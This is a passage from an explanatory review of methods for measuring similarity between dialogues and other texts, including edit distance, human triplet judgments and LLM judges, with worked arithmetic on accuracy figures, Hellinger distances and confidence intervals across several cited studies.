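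The formula scores the two kettle chats described at the start as further apart than this, although averaged embeddings score them as identical. The complaint and the apology swap places, so the formula can match only one of them. It has to delete the other and insert it elsewhere, which adds 2 to the distance.

### The check against labelled dialogues

Before turning to human judgments, Lavi and colleagues compared their measure, conversation edit distance, with the distance based on labelled moves, which averaged embeddings had matched poorly. On the scripted service dialogues, conversation edit distance correlated with it at 0.540, about twice the 0.265 of averaged embeddings. On the support forum, the correlations were 0.301 and 0.031. Another measure of document similarity got 0.097 on the service dialogues and 0.112 on the forum.

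They chose α to maximise the correlation with this same yardstick, but they did so on 100 held-out dialogues, and tuning one number is unlikely to double a correlation. A bigger concern is that the yardstick compares sequences, which favours a measure that also compares sequences over one that averages everything together. The result shows that the formula can recover some of a dialogue's flow from raw text without labels, but not that people care about flow when they judge similarity. On the forum, even the better measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the yardstick (0.301 squared).

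Later tests without human raters gave mixed results. In *TaskDiff*, conversation edit distance assigned service dialogues to the right domain, such as travel or dining, 86% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary embeddings and 95% for the paper's own measure. This result concerns only the topic of a dialogue. The edit distance also reacts strongly when someone shuffles 30% of a dialogue's utterances. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. *TaskDiff* considers it one because a customer who books the hotel before the flight wants the same things as one who books the flight first.

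Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, tested a method similar to conversation edit distance on generated service dialogues in which the agent goes off course early or late. For only two of the seven embedding models, aligning the turns in order ranked these departures better than averaging the turn embeddings did. Unlike conversation edit distance, their alignment method can match turns by different speakers and match one turn to several, so this is not a test of conversation edit distance itself. They write that they know of no distance designed for pairs of raw dialogues, but Lavi and colleagues had published one five years earlier.

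### The 500 triplets

On random triplets, the edit distance and a rival measure of document similarity picked the same candidate 68.4% of the time. Triplets on which the measures agree can't show which one is better, so Lavi and colleagues used 500 on which they disagreed. Five annotators judged each triplet and could answer "I can't decide". The researchers kept the 229 triplets on which at least four annotators chose the same candidate. The annotators agreed with the edit distance on 73.3% of these and with the rival measure on 26.7%.

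The two percentages must add up to 100 because each triplet has two candidates and the measures picked different ones, so exactly one of them matches the human choice. The 73.3% is therefore not the edit distance's accuracy on ordinary dialogues, and the rival measure's 26.7% doesn't mean that it does worse than chance on them.

Some arithmetic shows how much the study leaves open. Let a be the share of triplets on which people endorse the measures' choice when the two measures agree. Then the accuracy on random triplets would be

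edit distance: 0.684a + 0.316 × 0.733
rival: 0.684a + 0.316 × 0.267.

If a is 0.9, the edit distance gets 85% of triplets right and the rival measure gets 70%. If a is 0.6, they get 64% and 49%. The gap is about 15 points in both cases, but each measure's actual accuracy is unknown because people never judged the triplets needed to estimate a. The 15-point gap also assumes that people's judgments of the discarded triplets would have favoured the edit distance as strongly as their judgments of the retained ones did. If those judgments had favoured neither measure, the gap would be about 7 points.

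When human time is short, a sensible way to compare models is to choose items on which they disagree. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) did this with judgements of how different two faces look. Randomly chosen pairs of faces did not separate six candidate models, but pairs chosen for disagreement showed that one model was clearly best. The paper uses accuracy on such pairs to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark.

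When several models are compared, even their ranking on the disagreement items may not carry over to ordinary material. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a study of image recognition, the model that best predicted people's responses to the disagreement items did worse than most of the others on ordinary images of digits. That can't happen with just two measures and two candidates, because wherever the measures pick the same candidate, both are right or both are wrong. It could easily happen with an LLM judge run on the 229 triplets. The judge might match people on only 60% of them, well below the edit distance, and still be the better measure for an ordinary archive.

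### Triplets without a consensus

Of the 500 triplets, 229 met the consensus rule and 271 failed it. If five people answered by tossing coins, at least four would agree on 37.5% of triplets, or about 188, so the annotators did not beat chance by much. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because they could also answer "I can't decide", which made consensus less likely. Still, many of the triplets must have been close to a toss-up.

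However, if the annotators had answered at random, their agreements would have split about evenly between the two measures. They sided with the edit distance on about 168 of 229, which would almost never happen by chance. So the preference for the edit distance looks real, even though many of the individual answers behind it may be unreliable.

Keeping only the items on which annotators agree also makes a test easier, and is likely to inflate the reported accuracy. In a larger study using stories, *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), annotators decided which of two plot summaries was closer to an anchor summary. Two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 triplets, and a third broke the tie on 208 of the others. The competing systems, many of them built on language models, matched the human answer on 68.05% of the test triplets with initial agreement but on only 59.97%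 of those that needed a tie-break. Some of that drop comes from errors in the labels, since a two-to-one vote is more often wrong than a unanimous one.

Hatzel and colleagues also removed every triplet on which two language models agreed, because in a pilot the models did very well on the unfiltered task and people did only slightly better. After this filtering, GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt scored 67% and the best system scored 78%. Keeping only triplets on which models disagree lowers scores, while keeping only those on which people agree raises them, so an accuracy figure means little unless both filters are described.

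For similarity, the discarded triplets may be the interesting ones. If three annotators choose the candidate with the same topic and two choose the one with the same flow, nobody has necessarily made a mistake. The clerk and the manager from the opening example would disagree in this way. A judge that expressed high confidence on such a triplet would misrepresent human opinion whichever candidate it chose, but a test set limited to triplets on which annotators agreed can't reveal this. Jung and colleagues later cited Lavi and colleagues to support their view that human annotation of conversational dynamics is highly subjective and far too slow, and they built triplets with known answers instead.

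### What the raters were told

Lavi and colleagues told their annotators to weigh the topic and flow of the conversation and to ignore details such as names and dates. That is a reasonable definition of similarity, and without one the annotators might have agreed even less. But the instructions also partly determined the "human judgement" in this study, because they told annotators to consider flow, which the edit distance is sensitive to. With no guidelines, or with guidelines about tone and outcome, the 73.3% could have been different, perhaps much lower.

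The guidelines did not guarantee that the edit distance would win, because they also named topic, which a measure of document similarity should capture well. Naming the respects to compare also does not settle how much each should count. Hatzel and colleagues listed three for their annotators (the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme), left the weighting open, and asked them to tick those that had contributed significantly to each decision. The annotators ticked theme almost every time, course of action in 70% of cases and outcome in 42%. Their agreement about which ones mattered in a given triplet was close to chance (alphas from 0.05 to 0.11), although agreement on the choice itself reached 0.33.

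The choice of raters can matter as much as the instructions. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the quality of the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the gap. Panels seem at least as likely to disagree about dialogue similarity as about summary quality, because dialogues can be similar in many respects. Lavi and colleagues' result is best read as agreement with their annotators under their guidelines.

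### Triplets or ratings

Lavi and colleagues chose triplets over ratings of each pair because they thought precise ratings were too subjective. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) and *VICE* (2022) raise the same concern for simpler material, words and objects respectively, because people use numerical scales differently. One rater may never score above 3 and another never below it, yet both can choose the same candidate in every triplet. Hatzel and colleagues also note that a short scale can't separate close cases and that people struggle to use a long one consistently.

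Training can reduce some of the disagreement between judges. In *A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances* (2024), judges sat in a room together, heard pairs of utterances and rated their similarity on a slider from 1 to 5. They first heard three examples that illustrated the range, and they discussed their ratings for the first ten pairs and occasionally after that. Correlations between judges reached 0.72, though some of that agreement may reflect a convention the judges worked out together. Utterances are also quick to judge. By the end, the group was rating more than two pairs a minute, which would be impossible with full support chats.

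Triplets show only relative similarity, however. If the anchor is about a lost parcel and both candidates are about passwords, one candidate must still be chosen as more similar. A judge could get every triplet right while scoring all pairs between 90 and 95 out of 100, which would make it useless for applying a cut-off. There are also many more triplets than pairs. Twenty dialogues make 190 pairs but 3,420 triplets, counting each dialogue as the anchor in turn, so a study can usually collect judgements for only a small sample.

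The answer can also depend on which alternatives people see. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw only "sunrise" and "sunset" rated them less similar than other people rated "sunrise" and "sunbeam". When people saw both pairs together, they rated "sunrise" and "sunset" as more similar. On its own, that pair brings to mind opposite times of day, but the comparison with a sunbeam makes it obvious how much a sunrise and a sunset share. Likewise, the two kettle chats could look like opposites on their own but similar beside a chat about passwords. A judge that scores pairs one at a time might therefore disagree with people's triplet choices partly because its input doesn't include the alternative.

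The best-known example of such context effects was small when the studies were repeated. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) found that people tended to choose Sweden over Hungary as more like Austria when the third option was Poland, and Hungary over Sweden when it was Norway. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated the studies and found an average shift of under five percentage points. Most of the shift seemed to come from vote-splitting, with Poland taking votes from Hungary. When people ranked all the options, the overall effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. This vote-splitting can't occur in a triplet with an anchor and two candidates, because there is no third option.

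Goldstone and colleagues found a problem that does affect this format. They showed 58 students a standard shape and two others, which varied in angle, size and colour, and asked which was more like the standard. Twenty-two of the students made circular choices to a statistically significant degree, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most of the 22 tended to choose whichever shape in the pair had the largest advantage on a single feature. If people do this with dialogues, they might choose by topic in one triplet and by flow in the next.

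No set of pairwise scores can reproduce such a circle. A judge that scores A closer to the anchor than B, and B closer than C, also scores A closer than C, so it must disagree with at least one of the three human choices. Circles may be rare, since Goldstone and colleagues adjusted the shapes for each student until the three dimensions mattered about equally, and pilot tests without this step produced none. Having annotators compare three candidates two at a time, in all three pairings and against the same anchor, would test whether dialogues produce circles too.

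## Language-model judges compared directly with human similarity judgements

The closest direct test of LLM judges against human similarity judgements used teachers' written comments. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether language models notice the same things as experienced teachers when reading a lesson transcript or a student's essay. They needed a way to tell whether two comments express the same idea, so they collected experts' similarity judgements and tested 36 automatic measures, including LLM judges, against them.

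### Picking the odd one out

Eleven maths teachers read four transcripts of middle-school lessons, each 300 to 600 lines long, and wrote notes on what the students seemed to understand. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote two more sets of notes per transcript. For the second dataset, 32 English teachers and four language models gave feedback on 18 student essays. Annotations in both datasets averaged about 140 words.

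Other teachers then compared these annotations three at a time and picked the one most different from the other two. Ten maths teachers made 640 choices and seven English teachers made 458. They were asked to compare the underlying ideas or, for the feedback, the changes the student was asked to make, and to ignore style, tone and length. The judge got almost the same instructions, so differences in the instructions are unlikely to explain any disagreement between the judge and the teachers.

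These triplets have no anchor, unlike those of Lavi and colleagues. Picking C as the odd one out means judging A and B the most similar pair, so each choice gives information about all three pairs.

The items are single-author annotations with no turns, not dialogues. The maths notes are about conversations, but nobody compared the conversations themselves. The study can therefore show whether a judge recognises similar content when told to ignore style, but not how turn order affects a judge's score.

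### Yes or no, a number, or the odd one out

Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) first reported their results in a preprint, also called *IDEAlign*. There they turned the experts' choices into a score for each pair:

sim(A, B) = (triplets in which neither A nor B is picked) / (triplets that contain both A and B).

If two comments appear together in five triplets and the experts pick the third comment in four of them, the pair scores 0.8. The researchers ranked all the pairs by this score and used Spearman's correlation to compare the ranking with the judge's.

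The researchers prompted the judge in three ways. In the first, it answered yes or no to whether two comments were similar. In the second, it gave a similarity score between 0 and 1. For both of these, the researchers averaged ten answers per pair. In the third, the judge picked the odd one out, and the researchers converted its answers into pair scores with the formula above.

| Judge and material | Yes or no | Numeric score | Odd one out |
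|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, essay feedback | 0.469 | 0.555 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4.1, maths notes | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini, essay feedback | 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths notes | 0.525 | 0.619 | 0.641 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, essay feedback | 0.499 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, maths notes | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.570 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, essay feedback | 0.379 | 0.502 | 0.613 |
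| Claude Sonnet 4, maths notes | 0.520 | 0.565 | 0.589 |

The odd-one-out prompt did best in seven of the eight rows, though sometimes by very little. In the other row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the maths notes, that prompt did worst.

Most uses of dialogue similarity ask for a number, so the middle column matters most for them, and it is not very impressive. On the essay feedback, GPT-4.1's numeric scores did no better than the best of 16 embedding models, which reached 0.563. On the maths notes they did much better than any embedding model, none of which got above 0.2, but only slightly better than the best topic model, at 0.518. (A topic model describes each text by the mix of topics its words suggest.)

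Part of the advantage of the odd-one-out prompt may come from how the researchers built the benchmark. If two comments appeared mostly in triplets with a very different third comment, the experts would nearly always pick the third, giving the pair a high similarity score even if the two had little in common. A judge that saw the same triplets would inflate the score in the same way, while a judge that scored the pair on its own would not. The odd-one-out judge would then agree better with the experts without judging similarity any better. A fairer comparison would also test the formats against human ratings of single pairs, which Nam and colleagues did not collect because they considered such ratings too unreliable.

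In the preprint, the researchers also resampled the experts' choices many times and ranked the pairs again each time. The resulting correlations were 0.906 for the feedback and 0.812 for the maths notes, well above any judge's. These correlations measure the stability of one group's ranking, not the agreement between two groups, so they are not a human ceiling. Two separate panels of teachers would probably agree less closely, because each resample reuses about 63% of the original choices.

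Resampling also showed that the feedback rankings needed about 300 choices to be stable, with correlations above 0.8, while the maths notes needed at least 600, nearly all of the data. The maths notes needed so many because four transcripts with 15 sets of notes each make 420 pairs, and 640 triplets cover three pairs each, so the average pair appears in fewer than five triplets. Whole dialogues are longer, so each choice would also take much more time.

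### Comparing distributions of choices

For the published paper, Nam and colleagues changed the main measure. Instead of ranking pairs, they compared the experts' choices with the judge's in each triplet. The share of experts who pick each comment forms a distribution, and asking the judge the same question five times produces another. The Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

H(p, q) = √[ ½ · Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ].

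It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no choice in common.

Suppose four teachers compare three notes on a lesson about exponents. Notes A and B are both about students confusing 10² with 10 × 2, while note C is about how the students argue with each other. Three teachers pick C and one picks B, so p = (0, 0.25, 0.75). The judge picks C all five times, so q = (0, 0, 1). The squared differences between the square roots are 0, 0.25 and 0.018. Half their sum is 0.134, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.37.

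Guessing each note with equal probability would give a distance of 0.46. If the judge had picked C four times and A once, its distance would have been 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, even though C was still its usual answer. This is because the measure heavily penalizes any choice that no expert made.

These are the average distances for the main methods, where lower is better:

| Method | Maths notes | Essay feedback |
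|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1, numeric scores | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Nam and colleagues report the LLM judge's advantage as 11% on the maths notes and 18% on the feedback. But an appendix lists one embedding model that reached 0.415 on the feedback after statistical post-processing, which cuts the judge's advantage there to about 10%. With uncertainties of 0.029 for the judge and 0.018 for the embedding model, even that gap may be partly due to chance.

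The size of the judge's remaining error is hard to interpret. A uniform guess has a distance of 0.650 from a distribution in which one comment gets every vote. The maths baseline is 0.650 with a standard error of 0.000, so each maths triplet seems to have been judged by only one expert, or by experts who all agreed. If teachers in general would split 70/20/10 on a typical triplet, a judge that reproduced this split perfectly would still have an average distance of about 0.51 from single votes drawn from it. GPT-4.1's 0.541 could therefore be close to the best possible result for a judge that matches expert opinion, or far from it. The paper doesn't report the distance between one group of experts and another, which would help show which is true.

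The comparison between numeric scores and odd-one-out answers has a problem of its own here. Most of the methods produce only pair scores, so the researchers had to convert these into choices. Their rule simplifies to

P(A is the odd one out) = sim(B, C) / [sim(A, B) + sim(A, C) + sim(B, C)].

If B and C score 0.9 and the other two pairs score 0.8, A gets a probability of only 0.36. A measure that identified the odd one out in every maths triplet, but by margins this small, would have an average distance of 0.632, barely better than guessing. The rule penalises any measure whose scores lie close together, as those of embeddings and LLM judges often do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which tests models against more than 450,000 human choices about objects, avoids this problem by taking the item outside the most similar pair as the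 odd one out, however small the margin. The rank correlations in the preprint don't depend on the spread of the scores either, so they are better evidence that the odd-one-out format helps.

### Sensitivity to context and style

The teachers who compared the comments said that background information, such as the purpose of the lesson, was useful, but it had mixed effects on the language-model judges. In the preprint, adding this information lowered GPT-4.1's rank correlation by 11% on the feedback and 6% on the maths notes, and GPT-4o-mini's by 28% and 8%. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 14% and 4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 5% on the feedback and rose by 17% on the maths notes.

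On the feedback, giving GPT-4.1 the extra information raised its distance from 0.374 to 0.455, which is slightly worse than counting shared words. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the distance from 0.374 to 0.444. Neither change had much effect on the maths notes. Since 0.374 is the best result of the settings tried, a developer who writes a different prompt for the same task shouldn't expect to match it. Nam and colleagues suggest that the judges lack the domain knowledge to use the extra information, but the mixed results could also come from sensitivity to wording.

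They also tested whether style affects the scores. They took the two maths notes with the lowest average similarity and rewrote both in a more formal style, intending to leave the content unchanged. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82% with five embedding models and by 5% with GPT-4.1, but fell by 2% with Claude Sonnet 4.

This is encouraging for the judges, but two texts are very little evidence, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme after almost any edit. The rewriting also altered the content a little, because the formal version of one note leaves out the explanation that the number the students count is the exponent. Percentage changes on different scales are hard to compare, because a small rise from a low starting score looks large.

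### Triage, and the two sets of results

The preprint presents LLM judges as a way to annotate at scale once they agree well enough with experts. The published paper is more cautious and recommends them for triage, with experts still reviewing the results.

Some of its results suggest that a teacher with little time could start with the annotations that a judge flags as unusual. The researchers took the quarter of annotations that experts picked most often as the odd one out, and checked how many were also in the judge's top quarter. By chance, 25% would be there. GPT-4.1 found 87% of them (13 out of 15) among the maths notes and 62% among the feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 found 80% and 71%.

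The judge agreed with experts less often on close cases. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice on 71% of the maths triplets that experts rated easy and 44% of those they rated difficult. Guessing would match a third. An appendix gives 73% and 35% for the same comparison. On the feedback triplets, the figures were 70% and 25%, though the standard error suggests that the difficult group had only about 20 triplets. Most comparisons between a good simulated user and a slightly better one would presumably be close cases.

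The published paper repeats GPT-4.1's rank correlations of 0.618 and 0.683, so the change in tone doesn't mean that the judges got worse between versions. The preprint's gain of 9–30% is an increase in rank correlation, while the published 11–18% is a decrease in Hellinger distance, so the two ranges can't be compared. Rank correlation pools choices from different triplets before comparing anything, which lets some errors cancel out, whereas the Hellinger distance counts the error in each triplet before averaging. A judge can therefore produce a decent overall ranking of pairs and still disagree with experts on many individual triplets.

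All of these judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer ones. Current models would probably do better, particularly at using context. A rerun would be easy because the maths annotations and the expert choices are available, but it would need more than one expert per maths triplet to show how closely a judge matches the experts as a group.

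### Stories and the order of events

Stories resemble dialogues more closely than teachers' comments do, because the order of events matters. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked people which of two short stories was closer to a reference story. Humans wrote some of the stories and six language models wrote the others, all in response to prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The three stories in each triplet shared a prompt, so they had the same general subject. Two annotators judged each of 100 triplets.

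The guidelines explicitly covered the order of events. One example pairs a story in which Alice survives a shipwreck and then starts living life to the fullest with one in which she is already doing so when the shipwreck happens. Annotators learned that these stories share a theme but differ in their course of action. The kettle chats with the complaint and apology reversed are related in much the same way.

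The two annotators agreed on 86% of the triplets. GPT-5, used as the judge, agreed with them 81% of the time on average. With 100 triplets, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

However, a judge could have agreed with the annotators on many of the triplets without following the plots. In 53 of them, a model had written the reference and one candidate came from a more similar source, meaning either the same model or, if a human had written the other candidate, a different model. The annotators chose the candidate from the more similar source about 92% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with them on about 90% of these triplets, but a judge could have done as well simply by recognising machine-written prose. In another 36 triplets, models had written both candidates and neither was the source of the reference. On these, GPT-5's agreement with the annotators dropped to 68%, and the annotators'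 agreement with each other dropped to 75%.

The judge and the annotators also had different instructions. The judge had to answer questions about setting, tone and style as well as plot before giving an overall verdict, while the annotators had to ignore style and the concrete setting. This difference makes it harder to know why the judge agreed with the annotators.

D K and Hatzel also tried a second method, in which they had GPT-5 reduce each story to its theme, events and outcome, then compared embeddings of these summaries. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, slightly more than the judge did. Because the summaries remove most of the style, this suggests that style was not essential to matching the annotators' judgements. The result also shows that embeddings can do well when a language model first extracts what matters, whereas the embedding models in *IDEAlign* worked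 on the raw comments.

GPT-5 agreed with the annotators more often when it was more confident. It agreed with them on 92.8% of the 69 triplets where it gave the highest confidence rating, and its agreement on the other 31 works out to about 55%, close to chance. Dropping the uncertain answers would therefore make the remaining ones more reliable, but it would also leave mostly easy triplets.

In the larger story study by Hatzel and colleagues, the filtering left mostly hard triplets instead. The best system scored 78%. It takes a majority vote over several answers from one model and, in hard cases, compares the separate aspects of a story. The researchers estimate that a single annotator is also right 78% of the time, and conclude that the system does about as well as a single annotator.

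The comparison is probably unfair to the system. The annotator's 78% is an estimate of accuracy against ideal labels, while the system's 78% is its agreement with the actual labels, of which at most about 89% are correct by the same estimate. If the system's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, its true accuracy a satisfies

0.78 = 0.89a + 0.11(1 − a),

which gives about 86%. The estimate assumes that all triplets are equally hard and all annotators equally good, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the best systems may have been better at this task than a single careful annotator.

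The annotators also chose whichever story came first about 58% of the time. The competing systems showed almost no such preference on average, although a few did individually. Because every annotator saw the two candidates in a triplet in the same order, this bias could affect the labels. A study of dialogues should show each order to half of its raters, or it may count a judge's lack of order bias as an error.

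None of these results isolates the effect of the order of events. In a separate part of the competition, where systems had to compare stories using only embeddings, the winning entry used only a description of each story's course of action and got 72% right. But such a description includes the events themselves as well as their order, so the result doesn't show that the order helped.

### The missing test on whole dialogues

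No published study appears to have compared an LLM judge's similarity scores for whole dialogues with people's judgements, apart from small checks inside papers on simulated users. Several studies measure something closely related.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) compares people with a language-model judge on 150 whole conversations, but on how well the speaker showed empathy rather than on similarity. Rankings based on human choices correlated with the judge's rankings at 0.85. Yet when two conversations were only one point apart on the judge's scale, people preferred the higher-scoring one just 51% of the time. The researchers sampled conversations evenly across the judge's ranking, so easy comparisons probably raised the correlation, as they do in a mixed archive of chats.

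In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two newer judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared user satisfaction in 175 pairs of dialogues. The judges agreed with individual people 59.0% of the time (a kappa of 0.337), while people agreed with one another 47.4% of the time (0.189). Ties caused some of the disagreement. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, Gemma 4 in 0.6% and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. When both judges picked the same dialogue and the human rater didn't call a tie, agreement rose to 83.2%. If people find two candidate dialogues equally close to an anchor as often as they found two dialogues equally satisfying, a judge that almost never calls a tie will report differences that many people don't see.

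*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) measures similarity between the two speakers in one dialogue rather than between dialogues. GPT-4o's scores for stylistic similarity correlated more strongly with ratings from outside observers than with ratings from the users who had taken part. A customer and a quality manager might likewise disagree about whether two support chats were similar, and the language model's score would probably be closer to the manager's rating.

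There is also no clean comparison of numeric scores and choices on dialogue material. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for models that imitate particular people, checked its judge against human annotators on 50 items in each format. When the judge chose among four options, its kappa with the annotators was 0.646, against 0.673 between the annotators. When it gave scores from 1 to 5, its Spearman correlation with them was 0.591, against 0.605 between the annotators. The judge came close to the level of agreement between annotators in both formats, but kappa and Spearman correlation are different measures, so these results can't show which format worked better.

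For whole dialogues, the nearest substitute for human similarity judgements is a set of triplets with known answers. Jung and colleagues built it by having a language model write new conversations that either followed the dynamics of an anchor conversation or did not.

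## Test cases built so that the right answer is known

Jung and colleagues built 50 of these triplets, each with a real conversation as the anchor and two simulated ones to compare with it. They used the triplets to test their own measure, ConDynS, and several simpler measures, including the plain LLM judge that gave a score from 1 to 100.

### How ConDynS compares two conversations

ConDynS also uses a language model, but has it make several small judgements instead of one large one. The model first summarises each conversation in at most 80 words. It is instructed to leave out topics and arguments and to describe tone, intentions (agreement, accusation, concession), strategies such as rhetorical questions, and the moments when tension changes. The model then splits the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as "Speaker 2 questions the claim" followed by "Speaker 1 responds defensively".

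Next, the model reads the list from conversation A beside the full transcript of conversation B. It gives each pattern a score from 0 to 1 for how well it appears in B and in the right place. If A has n patterns with scores s₁, …, sₙ, the match in this direction is their average:

(A → B) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

The model repeats this with B's list and A's transcript, and ConDynS is the average of the two directions:

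ConDynS(A, B) = ½ · [(A → B) + (B → A)].

The scoring prompt gives a few reference points. A pattern scores 0 if nothing in the transcript matches it and 0.6 if some passage resembles it. It scores 1 if a passage matches exactly and comes either at the start or right after the previous pattern. A resemblance that comes a couple of turns late scores 0.35. A pattern that appears before the ones it should follow should score much lower, but the prompt gives no number, so the penalty is left to the model.

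The first kettle chat has the patterns "customer complains in exasperation" and "agent apologises and offers a remedy", and the second has the same patterns in reverse order. When the model checks the second chat for the first chat's patterns, it might score the complaint 0.6, because it is present but not at the start, and the apology 0.2, because it comes before the complaint. The average is 0.4. Checking the first chat for the second's patterns gives the same average by symmetry, so ConDynS is 0.4.

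A third chat is identical to the first except that the customer ends by saying thanks. Both of the first chat's patterns appear in it exactly and in order, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. In the other direction, the thank-you has no match, which gives (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. ConDynS is 0.83, so the chat with the extra turn is much closer to the first chat than the reversed one is. Averaged embeddings would rank the reversed chat as closer.

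Scores for real conversations tend to be lower than these. Jung and colleagues present two conversations as similar, one about ghosts and one about video games, from ChangeMyView, a web forum where people invite others to change their minds. In both, one speaker probes the other's position, and the other clarifies it and stands firm. The pair scores 0.544. The ghost conversation scores 0.112 when paired with one about a gun lobby, in which the speakers soon agree.

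The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore which speaker does what. ConDynS can therefore match a rude customer and a patient agent with a patient customer and a rude agent, whereas Lavi and colleagues' edit distance never matches turns by different speakers. Ignoring who does what makes sense for debates between strangers, but in customer service it would mean scoring two very different chats as alike.

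### The 50 triplets

The anchors come from *How did we get here?* by Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024), who manually summarized the dynamics of 50 ChangeMyView conversations. One annotator read each transcript and drafted notes. A second annotator, who could not see the transcript, questioned the first about tone and turning points, then wrote the final summary. The work took about 140 hours. The summaries average 71 words, and the transcripts average 940.

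The conversations come in pairs on the same topic. In each pair, one conversation ended in a personal attack that moderators removed, and the other did not. The annotators worked from transcripts without the last three turns or the attack, so they did not know how each conversation ended.

For each anchor, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the anchor's human-written summary and a topic, and the model wrote a new conversation with the same dynamics, called the match. They produced the decoy by giving the model the summary of the anchor's partner. A measure gets the triplet right if it scores the match as strictly more similar to the anchor than the decoy is.

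They had first tried giving the model the anchor's transcript instead of a summary, but the model copied the transcript's wording and sentence structure even when the topic changed. One anchor contained a sentence beginning "Even if that's true in the election", and the copy had "Even if that's true, the market is shifting." A measure of shared wording could have spotted such copies easily.

To see how much topic affects each measure, Jung and colleagues made three versions of each triplet. In the same-topic version, the match and the decoy both have the anchor's topic. In the different-topic version, both have a topic borrowed from another triplet. In the adversarial version, the match has a borrowed topic and the decoy has the anchor's topic, so a measure that relies on topic will pick the decoy.

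### The plain judge's results

The table gives the share of the 50 triplets that each measure got right, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure and input | Same topic | Different topic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConDynS, pattern list against transcript | 92% (81–97) | 94% (84–98) | 86% (74–93) |
| ConDynS, pattern list against pattern list | 86% (74–93) | 80% (67–89) | 84% (71–92) |
| LLM judge, transcripts | 58% (44–71) | 68% (54–79) | 44% (31–58) |
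| LLM judge, summaries | 80% (67–89) | 72% (58–83) | 56% (42–69) |
| Embeddings, transcripts | 52% (39–65) | 50% (37–63) | 2% (0–10) |
| Embeddings, summaries | 66% (52–78) | 74% (60–84) | 66% (52–78) |

The third row is the most relevant to anyone who pastes two transcripts into a prompt and asks for a similarity score. The judge chose correctly on 29 of 50 triplets when the topic was held constant, and on 22 when topic was set against dynamics. Neither result is clearly different from chance, even though the prompt told the judge to consider order and ignore topic.

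Some of the judge's errors may be ties. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three newer models scored the quality of 15,406 chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Between 75% and nearly 100% of each model's scores were multiples of five, and two replies picked at random tied 10–14% of the time. Jung and colleagues count a tie as an error, so a judge with no ability that tied on 12% of triplets would get only (1 − 0.12)/2, or 44%, right. This happens to match the actual judge's adversarial result. Nobody has reported the tie rate for this test, and similarity scores may tie more or less often than quality scores. ConDynS averages many fractional scores, so it should rarely tie.

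Jung and colleagues do not report intervals. The ones in the table use Wilson's formula, where p is the share correct, n is the number of triplets and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on small tests. The embeddings got only one answer right in the adversarial condition, and for that result the formula gives an interval from −2% to 6%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested such formulas on simulated benchmarks and found that the familiar one gives intervals that are too narrow. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval for small tests.

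Even the Wilson intervals are probably too narrow, because the triplets overlap. The summary that produces the match for one anchor also produces the decoy for its partner, so one vague summary can make two triplets unreliable. If the 50 triplets carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval would widen to 27–63% for the judge's 44% and to 75–98% for ConDynS's 92%.

Comparisons between measures are firmer, because all the measures were tested on the same triplets. In the same-topic condition, ConDynS got 17 more triplets right than the judge that read transcripts. Even if that judge was right on all four triplets that ConDynS got wrong, the worst case for ConDynS, a lead that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests, assuming the triplets are independent. ConDynS's lead over the judge that read summaries is only six triplets in the same-topic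 condition, which could be luck. The evidence that comparing patterns with a transcript works better than comparing two lists is also weak. The gap is seven triplets with different topics, but only three with the same topic and one in the adversarial condition.

### The effect of topic

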